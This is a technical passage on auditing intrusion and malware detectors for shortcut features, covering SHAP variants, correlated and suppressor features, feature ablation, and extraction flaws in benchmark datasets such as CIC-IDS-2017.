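BiasSeeker's other checks examine whether a field would still work in other settings, which ablation on one dataset can't show. One compared recordings of the same applications on a fast, stable network and on a slow, unreliable one. The distribution of TCP window size differed greatly between the two networks, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 2.36, where 0 means identical distributions. For packet length, the divergence was only 0.06. Window size is therefore a poor choice for a classifier that has to work on both networks, even if it scores well on each.

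### Using SHAP to explain failure on another network

In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) used attribution to investigate why intrusion detectors failed on traffic from other networks. They trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of industrial and household device traffic, then tested them on two datasets from other networks, Gotham and WUSTL-IIoT.

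To stop the models from memorising port numbers, they replaced each port with one of four categories: none, below 1,024, 1,024 to 49,151, or above 49,151. The other features were the protocol and four TCP flags, which mark events such as a connection opening or closing.

All four models had an F1 score of about 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset. When attacks kept their natural share of the data, F1 fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on Gotham and between 0.09 and 0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT. The models therefore did little or no better than a rule that flags everything as an attack, which would score 0.19 on Gotham, where attacks made up 10.6% of the data, and 0.14 on WUSTL-IIoT, where they made up 7.3%.

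The top five features by SHAP value were all port categories in both the decision tree and one of the neural networks. They accounted for 83% of total attribution in the tree and 73% in the network. The tree's top feature, a missing destination port, occurred in 40.5% of the attacks in Edge-IIoTset but 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT. Hakim and colleagues conclude that coarser port values moved the shortcut instead of removing it.

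The frequencies are good evidence that this feature could not help the tree find attacks on the other networks. They also suggest an artifact that the study does not discuss. The published scores imply that half of the Edge-IIoTset sample were attacks, so about 20% of all records were attacks without a destination port. ICMP messages, which have no ports, made up only 11.5% of the training traffic, and nearly all the rest was TCP, which always uses ports. At least 8% of the records therefore seem to have lost their port during data processing.

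Hakim and colleagues made the ports coarser but never removed them, so they did not test the SHAP result by ablation. Retraining without the eight port features and testing on all three datasets would show whether ports caused the failure. Other differences could have contributed. For example, WUSTL-IIoT has no TCP flags, so the researchers filled those features with zeros.

Their finding that WUSTL-IIoT looks easier than Gotham on balanced test data but harder on unbalanced data is also doubtful. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that attacks made up about 37% of the "balanced" WUSTL-IIoT sample and only 10% of the Gotham one. F1 rises with the share of attacks, so this difference alone could explain the reversal.

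Hakim and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Layeghy and Portmann as the closest earlier work to their own. That study used explanations to show that the important features change from one dataset to another, but according to Hakim and colleagues, it did not remove a suspected feature to test its effect. They also cite a 2026 study by Bilal and colleagues that excluded IP addresses and ports from the start. Its models still lost up to 30 points of macro-F1 when transferred between Internet-of-Things datasets, so ports are unlikely to be the only reason such detectors fail on a new network.

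## When features are correlated

In the VPN and Heartbleed audits, several features carried the same information, so the detectors did not depend on the one the decision tree had selected. Such correlation can make both attribution and ablation misleading, as an example with two features shows.

### Two features that always agree

Let *a* and *b* be binary features that are always equal in the data and are 1 half the time. The label is 1 whenever they are. Suppose *a* is a real sign of an attack and *b* is an artifact. A detector that outputs *b* relies entirely on the artifact, but on every sample in the data it gives the same output as a detector that outputs *a*, which doesn't use the artifact at all.

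SHAP needs a value *v*(*S*) for the model's output when only the features in *S* are known, and there are two ways to fill in the rest. Interventional SHAP draws the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones:

*v*(*S*) = *E*[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest)]

Conditional SHAP draws them only from samples that match the known values:

*v*(*S*) = *E*[*f*(*X*) | *X*_S = *x*_S]

The detector that outputs *a* gives 1 on the sample (1, 1) and 0.5 on average, so the attributions for that sample sum to 0.5. Under the interventional rule, knowing *b* leaves the expected output at 0.5 and knowing *a* raises it to 1, so *a* gets 0.5 and *b* gets 0. Under the conditional rule, knowing that *b* is 1 implies that *a* is 1 too, so either feature alone raises the expected output to 1. Each feature contributes 0.5 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, which averages to 0.25. The artifact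 *b* therefore gets half the credit, even though the detector never reads it.

The table adds two other detectors that make the same decisions on this data. All three are right every time before masking.

| Detector outputs 1 if | Interventional SHAP (*a*, *b*) | Conditional SHAP (*a*, *b*) | Accuracy with *a* set to 0 | Accuracy with *b* set to 0 | Accuracy with both set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
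| *a* is 1 | 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| either is 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| both are 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The second detector reads both features, yet setting either one to 0 doesn't change its output. An auditor who masked one feature at a time this way would conclude that the detector uses neither. The result also depends on the replacement value. Setting *a* to 1 makes this detector always output 1, which lowers accuracy to 50%, while shuffling *a* lowers it to 75%. Retraining without *a* or without *b* leaves accuracy at 100% for every detector in the table.

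### The dispute over interventional and conditional SHAP

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule but, for convenience, computed it with the interventional one. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional rule is the right one. Their first example is the detector above that outputs *a*. They distinguish the properties of a real object from the numbers fed into an algorithm. The properties may influence each other, but anyone can change the numbers one at a time, and only the numbers cause the output. They conclude that dropping an input should mean replacing it with values that don't depend on the remaining inputs.

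Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the conditional rule. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but the interventional attribution for sex fell to zero. Conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both networks. A detector could similarly ignore the sender's address and identify the machine from other header fields. Interventional SHAP would correctly give the address zero attribution, but an auditor would be wrong to infer that the detector doesn't recognise the machine.

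Their other objection concerns unrealistic inputs. In an artificial dataset of 10,000 points with 20 features, 1% were outliers whose first five features disagreed with the other 15. A detector found every outlier. An explanation counted as correct if those five features had the five largest attributions. With interventional SHAP, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data had very little noise, and two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Interventional SHAP mixes values from different points, which creates new disagreements between features, so many of the mixtures looked like outliers themselves.

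*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the question. It calls interventional SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data". In one of its tests, a linear model predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional SHAP also assigned importance to body mass index, which the model did not use, because it is correlated with the features the model did use.

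Two further experiments favor different methods, the first interventional SHAP and the second conditional SHAP. In the first, setting an applicant's top-ranked features to their averages lowered a model's predicted risk of loan default much more when interventional SHAP had ranked them. This result is nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional attribution is exactly how much the score falls when that feature is set to its average. In the second, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 because the model had kept only some of each group of correlated genes, and conditional SHAP also gave credit to the rest.

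Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that both rules have serious faults. The conditional rule requires a model of how every subset of features predicts the others, and its attributions depend on which columns the auditor chooses to include. The interventional rule depends on the model's behaviour on inputs unlike any it was trained on. They cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated against people on real inputs but behaved fairly on the mixtures that KernelSHAP creates. A dishonest vendor could hide a shortcut from an auditor in the same way.

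### Which rule suits a shortcut audit

Interventional SHAP is the better choice for determining whether a model uses the artifact, because it never credits a feature whose value can't affect the output. However, its explanations depend partly on the model's outputs for impossible inputs. In the example, half of the mixtures it creates when only *a* is known have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which never happens in the data. Training did not determine the detector's output for these inputs. Mixing real traffic features can also produce inputs that break protocol rules.

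Conditional SHAP is better suited to finding which features in a dataset carry the artifact's information. Frye and colleagues tested this on survey data with ten yes-or-no features by training a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features. Shapley values computed from these models' accuracies agreed with conditional SHAP for the single original model. Interventional SHAP therefore corresponds roughly to test-time masking, which describes the existing detector, and conditional SHAP to retraining ablation, which describes what a model could learn from the data. The comparison with retraining holds only if the model being explained has learned nearly all the information the features carry about the label.

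The auditor also has to check which rule the software applies. According to Kumar and colleagues, KernelSHAP is interventional in practice. TreeSHAP has an interventional version and a second version that estimates conditional averages from the training samples that reached each leaf. The second version gives no credit to a feature that no tree contains, but it can credit a feature that appears in a split without affecting the output. The warning in *Explainable Deep Learning* about credit for unused features therefore applies to this version only in that narrower case.

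*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position by accounting for how changing one feature in the real world may change another. It divides a feature's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through other features. This could separate the effect of the sender's operating system from that of the header fields it sets, but the auditor has to know the causal order beforehand.

### Suppressor variables

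Some features earn a large weight although they are unrelated to the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain this with two features:

*x*₁ = *z* + η and *x*₂ = η

where *z* is the label, +1 or −1, and η is noise. For a security example, let *x*₁ be the packet rate on a server, which rises with attacks and with the ordinary load on the network, and let *x*₂ be the ordinary load, measured somewhere that attacks do not reach. The load alone can't predict attacks, but *x*₁ − *x*₂ equals *z* exactly. A detector with weights 1 and −1 is therefore perfect, and its second feature is a suppressor variable, which helps only by removing noise from another feature.

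In the general version, the two features have separate but correlated noise. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, one of the settings Wilming and colleagues plot, the best weights are 0.70 for the informative feature and −0.71 for the suppressor. The same setting implies these accuracies:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both features | 97% |
| Suppressor set to its average in the test data | 87% |
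| Suppressor shuffled in the test data | 81% |
| New model trained without the suppressor | 87% |
| New model trained on the suppressor alone | 50% |

Performance falls clearly whether you mask a suppressor or retrain without it, so you can't use either method to distinguish a suppressor from a feature that separates the classes. You can use the keep-only test or a plot of the feature's distribution in each class. In the Drebin+ audit, three features that were common in both benign apps and malware ranked highly for benign apps. Suppression may explain this, but a combination of the three could also have separated the classes.

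Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for about a dozen methods on this problem. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance and both kinds of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero attribution. One exception is the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is zero for the suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this idea to non-linear models by converting the weights of a local linear fit, such as LIME's. On a benchmark where the informative features are known, this method assigned less importance to uninformative features than other methods did.

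Testing each feature separately avoids suppressors but misses features that work only together. For example, if the label is 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1, neither feature predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, make the same point with the product of two binary features. Their example doesn't work as written, because either feature alone raises the chance that the product is 1. They propose a version of Shapley values that still credits features that work only together and removes false credit by setting the other features' values instead of observing them, but it requires a causal diagram of the data.

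A suppressor is not a shortcut in itself, since the class information comes from the other feature. A detector might give weight to an artifact because it acts as a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that a model that uses an attribute may only be removing that attribute's influence from other variables. For example, an intrusion detector could use a field that reveals the operating system to correct a packet statistic that differs between systems. Removing the field would then make the detector worse even on new networks, provided that the relation between the two features holds there. How often this happens in security data is unknown. In the experiments in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), SHAP, LRP and permutation all failed to reject suppressors. The paper describes the practical effect as hard to estimate and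 recommends simulations with realistic data.

A recent image experiment shows that a high attribution may be weak evidence of a feature's role. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, and in another, half of each did. The first network used the watermark as a shortcut, since its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. But five attribution methods highlighted the watermark about equally in both networks, and even in a third one trained without watermarks. The methods mostly responded to sharp edges in the picture, which a table of flow features doesn't have, so the effect may differ in size for intrusion detectors. An auditor can still use the same design, by training a second detector on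 data in which the suspected artifact is equally common in both classes and comparing the two sets of attributions.

### Removing TTL and its possible proxies from NetFlow data

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* removed suspected features from an intrusion detector in stages. It used two public datasets recorded by different institutions, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, in versions that share flow features. The researchers drew 50,000 benign flows and 50,000 attacks from each and first removed ports and DNS query numbers, which left 38 features.

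They first suspected the time-to-live field (TTL), which also separated attacks from benign traffic in the nPrintML audit's data. The sender's operating system sets the TTL, usually to 64 on Linux and Mac or 128 on Windows, and each router along the way subtracts one. In UNSW-NB15, different machines produced the benign traffic and the attacks, so a detector can use TTL to tell the two apart without learning anything about how attacks work.

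To find similar features, the researchers trained a one-split decision tree on each feature alone and flagged any with an F1 score above 0.90 on held-out data. They repeated the test after each round of removals, and it flagged two more groups: four measures of packet length and three TCP features (the server's flags and the largest window size in each direction). The researchers acknowledge that the test can't distinguish an artifact from a strong real signal. It also misses features that are predictive only in combination.

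They then trained XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 with three sets of features and tested it on both networks.

| Set | Removed | Features left | F1, same network | F1, other network | Attacks found, other network | Benign flows flagged, other network | Accuracy, other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | TTL | 36 | 0.997 | 0.049 | 3.4% | 38% | 33% |
| B | TTL and packet lengths | 32 | 0.997 | 0.028 | 1.5% | 4% | 49% |
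| C | TTL, packet lengths and the three TCP features | 29 | 0.997 | 0.812 | 87.1% | 27% | 80% |

The study doesn't report false alarms or accuracy for sets A and B, but both can be calculated from the published F1 scores and the share of attacks found, because the classes were the same size.

The researchers conclude that the leakage, their word for the effect of such artifacts, is spread across the features and not confined to a few columns. They base this on the score on the same network, which hardly changed, and the score on the other network, which got worse from A to B before it recovered.

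The second reason depends on the choice of measure. F1 ignores benign flows that the detector correctly lets through. Accuracy counts them, and it rises at every step, from 33% to 49% to 80%. With set A the detector did worse than guessing and flagged benign flows about eleven times as often as attacks, so some of the patterns it had learned were reversed on the new network. Removing the packet lengths eliminated most of those false alarms. The researchers explain the fall in F1 by saying that packet lengths carried useful information from one network to the other, but the drop in false alarms makes that less likely.

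The constant score on the same network shows that the remaining features can separate the classes there, whether through many weak artifacts, one strong proxy or real signs of an attack. The largest improvement came from removing just three TCP features. One of them, window size, varies with the operating system and the network, as TTL does, so it might account for most of the improvement. The study can't confirm this because it always removed the three TCP features together, and only along with the other two groups. It also has no transfer result for all 38 features, so the effect of removing TTL on transfer is unknown. In total, the study tested three of the eight possible ways to keep or remove the three groups.

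The researchers also chose Set C as the final feature set because of its score on the second network, then reported that score as a main result. Choosing the best of three sets is unlikely to explain a jump from 0.03 to 0.81, but it makes 0.81 a poor estimate of the score on a third network. Other results with the same 29 features were weaker. A random forest scored between 0.57 and 0.76 depending on the random seed, while flagging everything would score 0.67. XGBoost trained on the second network and tested on the first scored 0.07. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a detector can score well on the network it was trained on and still fail on another, but only weak evidence about how many features cause the failure.

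### Redundancy in other intrusion datasets

Other intrusion datasets also contain many redundant features. In a 2024 assessment, Subasi and colleagues found that 15 of the 91 features in a dataset of 5G traffic had a correlation of at least 0.95 with another feature, as did 30 of the 77 in UDPLag, a dataset of denial-of-service attacks. They removed these features, retrained their models and ranked the remaining features again. On UDPLag, features such as the smallest packet length and the average gap between packets disappeared from the top of the ranking. On the 5G data, they removed none of the neural network's top features, because none was strongly correlated with another feature.

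Subasi and colleagues conclude that correlation makes explanations even less consistent. But part of the change in ranking is automatic, because a removed feature can't appear in the new ranking. Their procedure also removes every feature in a correlated group instead of keeping one to represent it. Keeping one would show whether the ranking of the groups had changed, which matters more to an auditor.

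Subasi and colleagues also took the top three features from several models and attribution methods and trained a new decision tree on each trio. They required each tree to reach a Matthews correlation coefficient of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect classification and 0 is no better than chance. Only one of five trios met this threshold on the 5G data, and four of 11 did on UDPLag. They treat the failures as evidence that the explanations are inconsistent. Redundant features could also explain the failures, since a trio may consist of three versions of the same measurement and leave out a fourth feature that the model needs.

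In their 2026 comparison, El-Mahmoud and colleagues used attributions from a neural network to choose which inputs to keep, then retrained four kinds of classifier. Removing 85% of the inputs with a SHAP ranking lowered the median F1 score by 0.68 percentage points, and removing 90% with integrated gradients lowered it by 0.89 points. Some of the discarded inputs were probably almost empty, because the researchers had turned each category into its own column. Even so, if a detector can lose most of its inputs and still score almost as well, retraining it without one suspected feature will rarely lower its score, whether or not the original model used that feature.

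Redundancy may also explain some of the disagreement between attribution methods. On the four datasets in that study, the top-five feature lists from different model-and-method combinations overlapped by an average of only 0.17 to 0.32. Two methods count as disagreeing when they pick different features from the same correlated group. Comparing the lists by group instead of by feature would show how much of the disagreement is real, but the study doesn't do this.

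### Grouping features before attribution

The simplest remedy is to treat correlated features as one. For a grouped attribution, the auditor computes Shapley values with each group as a single player, so all its members are known or unknown together. In the example with *a* and *b*, the group gets 0.5 for all three detectors under both the interventional and the conditional rule. Drawing a group's replacement values from one real sample keeps its members consistent with each other, though not with the features outside the group. Grouping also saves time, since 20 groups have only about a million subsets.

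Adding up the separate attributions of correlated features is not the same as attributing them as a group, as Kumar and colleagues show with a duplicated feature. Suppose that *A* and *B* are independent, each is 1 half the time, and a detector raises an alarm if either is 1. For the sample (1, 1), each gets 0.125. If the dataset also contains *C*, an exact copy of *B*, conditional SHAP gives all three features 0.083. *A*'s attribution drops by a third although the detector's decisions are unchanged, and *B* and *C* together get 0.167 instead of 0.125. Treating *B* and *C* as one group gives 0.125 to *A* and 0.125 to the group. Retraining on duplicated columns can also reduce interventional attributions, because the new model may split its reliance between the copies. Mohseni and colleagues saw this when they copied 20 features of a malware detector.

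Two features can be correlated only because both predict the label, so auditors should group features for attribution by their correlation within each class. Suppose that a genuine signal and an artifact each match the label in 98% of samples and make unrelated mistakes. If the classes are equally large, the correlation between the two features is 0.92 across the whole dataset but zero within each class. Grouping them would mix evidence of an attack with an artifact. A high correlation within the classes suggests that two features measure the same thing, while a high correlation across the whole dataset suggests only that either could replace the other in a classifier. Pairwise correlations also miss proxies that several features form together, so auditors should also use what they know about how the features were computed.

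A grouped attribution can't show which feature in the group the model uses. This matters little if the whole group is suspect, as with the smallest and largest TTL. If the group also contains a legitimate feature, masking the features one at a time, with at least two replacement values, may show which ones affect the output.

### Cumulative removal and repeated attribution

Retraining moves the credit to whatever remains. If the auditor removes *a* from the example and trains a new detector, *b* gets the full 0.5. Suspects can therefore emerge that were not in the first ranking, and the auditor has to repeat the attribution after every removal:

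1. Compute grouped attributions for the original detector and mask the suspected groups in the test data, separately and together. These results describe the detector itself.
2. Remove the highest-ranked suspected group from the training and test data, and train new models with several seeds.
3. Compute the attributions again and check the new top groups against the objective and the frequency table.
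4. Remove the next suspected group as well, and continue until no top group is suspect or the score falls to the level of guessing.
5. Put the removed groups back one at a time, each time with the others still missing.

The last step addresses the weakness of the NetFlow study. When groups are only removed cumulatively, a sudden change seems to come from the group removed last, even if removing an earlier group at that point would have had the same effect. With only three or four groups, an auditor can test every combination.

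As with any retraining, results from later rounds reflect the dataset more than the original detector. Each round may also remove a real signal, especially one strongly correlated with an artifact. If the auditor uses a second network to decide when to stop, the final score has to come from a third network.

If two features agree in every sample, no choice of groups or order of removal can separate them. Masking can show which of them the existing detector uses, but not which one would still indicate an attack elsewhere. Determining that requires new samples in which the features differ, such as attacks launched from a machine that has so far sent only benign traffic.

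## When features are engineered

In feature engineering, an extraction program computes features from packets or bytes. Features are often correlated just because the same program computed them from the same data. An auditor who sees only the resulting table may create impossible inputs, miss faults in the extraction program and misread what a feature stands for.

### Inputs that break the rules

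Suppose a flow has three packets of 40, 60 and 1,400 bytes. The extraction program records a minimum of 40, a mean of 500, a maximum of 1,400 and a range of 1,360. If an auditor masks the maximum by setting it to 300, it falls below the mean, and the range no longer equals the maximum minus the minimum. Shrinking the largest packet itself to 300 bytes would also have changed the mean to 133 and the range to 260. LIME and interventional SHAP create similar impossible flows because they also change features separately.

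In their 2026 study of intrusion detectors, El-Mahmoud and colleagues describe four kinds of rules that real flows obey:

- Domain rules limit the values of a feature. A duration can't be negative, for example.
- Order rules compare features, such as maximum ≥ mean ≥ minimum.
- Protocol gates set features to zero where they don't apply, such as TCP flags in a flow that doesn't use TCP.
- Derived-feature rules fix a feature's value from others, as with the range.

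The rule-valid set is the set of inputs that satisfy every rule. The study's theorem concerns two detectors that respond identically to every query an attribution method could make about inputs in this set. If the method queries only these inputs, both detectors get the same attributions. If it also queries impossible inputs, a single response to one of them can make the attributions differ, even though no valid flow distinguishes the detectors.

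Two detectors that give every flow the same score can get different attributions from a method that uses gradients. In UDP traffic, for example, the number of TCP flags, *v*, is always 0, so a detector that outputs 0.5 and one that outputs 0.5 + *v* agree on every flow. But the gradient with respect to *v* is 0 for the first detector and 1 for the second.

To test the effect, El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed how LIME makes its perturbed copies. Their version draws a protocol from the training data, then draws the other discrete features from flows with that protocol. It then perturbs the continuous features and repairs any broken rules before the detector scores the copy. They compared this version with standard LIME on four datasets and three kinds of model. In the table, repeatability is the average Jaccard index between the top features of repeated runs. Accuracy is the correlation between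 the attributions and the change in output when the top features are replaced with averages. Each cell shows standard LIME first and the rule-based version second.

| Dataset | Neural network, repeatability | Random forest, repeatability | XGBoost, repeatability | Neural network, accuracy | Random forest, accuracy | XGBoost, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.23 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.62 | −0.05 → 0.20 | 0.18 → 0.66 | 0.14 → 0.38 |
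| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.44 → 0.50 | 0.50 → −0.05 | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.21 → 0.29 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 1.00 → 0.43 | 0.19 → −0.14 | 0.66 → 0.56 | 0.25 → 0.10 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 → 0.39 | 1.00 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 0.60 | 0.49 → −0.30 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.31 → −0.07 |

The study emphasises the six settings where repeatability fell from 1.0 to an average of 0.575, but in the other six it rose from an average of 0.31 to 0.58. The perfect scores came from all three models on just two datasets, which suggests that something in the setup caused them. Reusing a random seed would produce perfect scores, and the study doesn't report its seeds.

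Accuracy changed sign in five cases, four of them from positive to negative. The rule-based version was more accurate on average for the random forest (0.49 against 0.38) but much less accurate for the neural network (−0.07 against 0.28). Even the lower accuracy for the network doesn't show that the rule-based version's attributions were worse, because replacing features with averages can itself break the rules.

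El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed the sampling and the repair together, and they did not measure how often standard LIME's samples broke a rule. Repair may also change features other than the one under test. If it lowers the mean to fit a smaller maximum, the effect of both changes is attributed to the maximum.

An input can also meet every constraint and still be unrealistic. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) changed the protocol of attack flows in UNSW-NB15 to UDP and adjusted their round-trip and time-to-live values. The altered flows met the constraints of a published attack method and fooled every model tested. But many of the exploits need a TCP connection, so an attacker could not have sent them over UDP.

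The best remedy is to change the packets in the recording and rerun the extraction program, which updates all the dependent features together. When this is too slow, the auditor can count how many masked inputs break a rule, then repeat the test with the rules enforced. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses both measurements for attacks on intrusion detectors. If both tests support the same conclusion, the broken rules probably did not affect it.

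### Artifacts from the extraction program

Following the rules does not help if the extraction program computes the features wrongly. CICFlowMeter, which produced the flow features of CIC-IDS-2017, is a well-documented case. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) read its source code and compared its output with the original traffic recordings.

A TCP connection normally closes after each side has sent a packet with a FIN flag. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN, so the remaining packets, usually just two, became a separate flow with the same label as the original connection. A flow labelled as password guessing could therefore contain only the end of a connection and no password. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset.

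The program also ignored the RST flag, which aborts a connection, and sometimes swapped a flow's source and destination. The labels depended on addresses and time windows, so a swapped attack flow could be labelled benign. Many flows labelled as attacks were failed connections in which the attacker sent no data.

Engelen and colleagues repaired the program and extracted the flows again. They then relabelled attack flows without data, except for port scans, as "attempted", and counted these attempted flows as benign when training a random forest.

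| Measure | Original | Flow construction repaired | Attempted attacks relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP password guessing, flows | 7,934 | 3,984 | 3,973 |
| Bot traffic, flows | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 |
| Bot traffic, F1 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing, F1 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| All classes, accuracy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Overall accuracy stayed the same throughout, although half of the FTP attack flows disappeared in the first repair. Feature importance was more informative, showing that the forest used header length, packet count, segment size and TCP window size to tell the leftovers of different attacks apart. These values came from the attack tools' settings rather than the attacks themselves. Engelen and colleagues did not ablate the features, so it is unknown how much they affected the forest's score.

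The original forest used RST packets as a sign of bot traffic, because the machine controlling the bots had rejected about two thirds of their connections. After the relabelling, the absence of RST packets became an important sign of a bot. Repaired datasets therefore need their own audit, since some of the near-perfect F1 score may come from the relabelling itself, which moved 1,470 bot connections, most of them rejected, into the benign class.

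An extraction fault can also change the result of an ablation. Flood and colleagues tested CADE, a system for recognising attack types missing from its training data, on the original CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and on a version with corrected features and labels. The table gives F1 scores.

| Attack missing from training | Original, with timestamps | Original, without | Corrected, with timestamps | Corrected, without |
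|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.497 | 0.000 |
| Denial of service (Hulk) | 1.000 | 0.761 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Infiltration | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.993 | 0.996 |

They write that performance was severely degraded in every setup but the original one. Their figures support this for the original data without timestamps. On the corrected data, though, only the detection of SSH password guessing got much worse, and scores for the other two attacks stayed above 0.99. Timestamps seem essential for recognising infiltration on the original data, but removing them from the corrected data makes no difference. The corrections may have restored genuine differences between the classes or exposed another shortcut. Because the corrections changed both features and labels, the comparison can't show which one mattered.

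Processing can even add false flows to a dataset. In one recording from CTU-13, a botnet dataset, Flood and colleagues found several hundred UDP flows that had impossible values and never took place on the network.

An auditor can look for such faults by extracting features from the same recording with a second program. Engelen and colleagues published their repaired CICFlowMeter, and other researchers wrote a replacement, LycoSTand. *A Novel Approach to Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) describes how LycoSTand computes 82 equivalent features, updating them with each packet. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists corrected datasets made with both programs. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) used a third tool, HERA, to extract features again from UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2017.

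If a top feature loses its importance when another program computes the features, it may be an artifact of the first program. If it stays important, it may still be an artifact of the laboratory. The auditor also has to label the new flows, which can be difficult. Engelen and colleagues had to adjust the published attack times, which were imprecise.

The patched CICFlowMeter still lacks a standard active timeout, which would split long connections at regular intervals, according to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024). Its durations and byte totals can therefore differ from those a detector would receive on a real network. Repaired datasets can also contain many duplicates. The 2021 repair left 159,023 port scans in CIC-IDS-2017. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* started from a corrected release and kept only 7,695 after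 removing exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. With so many duplicates, a random split puts identical flows in both the training and the test data.

Some faults are visible only in the packets. Flood and colleagues grouped flows with nearly the same destination port, bytes sent and bytes received, picked a random flow from each group and found its packets in the raw packet capture. They checked, among other things, whether the label was right and whether the attack had worked. Sampling this way let them examine more than 65 attacks in seven datasets by hand. Of 38 published papers that used these datasets, only a few showed any sign that anyone had looked at the raw captures.

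### Hashed and embedded features

Tracing a feature back to the file is harder when its name has no fixed meaning. EMBER, the public benchmark of Windows programs, has this problem with imported functions. There are too many different functions to give each its own column, so EMBER uses a hash function, which assigns every name to one of a fixed number of buckets. In the 2018 version, 1,024 buckets hold all combinations of library and function. The value of bucket *k* is

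*v*ₖ = Σ ξ(*i*)

where the sum runs over the file's imports *i* that fall into the bucket, and ξ(*i*) is a sign, +1 or −1, that also comes from a hash.

With 10,000 different functions in a dataset, an average bucket holds about ten, and a given function has less than a 0.01% chance of having a bucket to itself. Suppose two functions share a bucket and both have a positive sign. The first writes into another program's memory and occurs in 20% of malware and no benign files. The second draws window borders and occurs in 5% of malware and 45% of benign files. If no file imports both, the bucket is active in 25% of malware and 45% of benign files. A linear model would probably treat an active bucket as evidence that a file is benign, so importing the first function would make malware more likely to be classified as benign.

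Attribution can correctly measure how much the bucket contributed, but the bucket's value still has more than one possible meaning. If the two functions have opposite signs, a file that imports both has a value of 0, the same as a file that imports neither.

An auditor can hash every name in the dataset and list those that land in a top-ranked bucket, since the bucket number alone can't be turned back into a name. The auditor can then tabulate how often each name appears in benign and malicious files. To find which name matters for a particular file, the auditor deletes one name from the file's import list, recomputes the hashed features and compares the scores. EMBER includes the unhashed import lists, so this doesn't require the programs themselves.

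Neural networks that read bytes or words have a related problem. They turn each byte or word into an embedding, a short list of numbers learned in training, and the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Suppose a word has the embedding (1, 0) and the next layer multiplies it by the weights (0.6, 0.2). Measured against an all-zero reference, the two numbers contribute 0.6 and 0. Rotating both the embedding and the weights by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.2, 0.6). The output is still 0.6, but all of it now comes from the second number.

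The sum of the attributions over the embedding dimensions is the same in both cases, so the auditor should compute it for each byte or word before ranking anything. A word may still be a generic token such as VulDeePecker's INT1, which stands for different numbers in different snippets, so the auditor has to look up which number it replaced in each snippet.

### The same data in another encoding

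Even features with clear names can rise or fall in a ranking because of how the developer encoded them. One-hot encoding, for example, gives each value of a field its own yes-or-no column. In *Impact of Feature Encoding on Malware Classification Explainability* (2023), it turned 77 features into 85,102 columns, which exhausted the computer's memory. The researchers then kept only the ten features that XGBoost ranked highest. Selecting features this way can remove an artifact before the audit begins, in which case the audit's findings don't apply to a detector trained on all the features.

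Splitting a field into one column per value also makes the field look less important. Suppose a field has 100 equally common values, and in each sample the active column gets an attribution of 0.5 and the others get 0. Each column then averages only 0.005. A feature that gets 0.05 on every sample would rank above all 100 columns, although the field as a whole matters ten times as much. Summing the attributions of each field's columns within each sample, before taking absolute values, restores the correct order.

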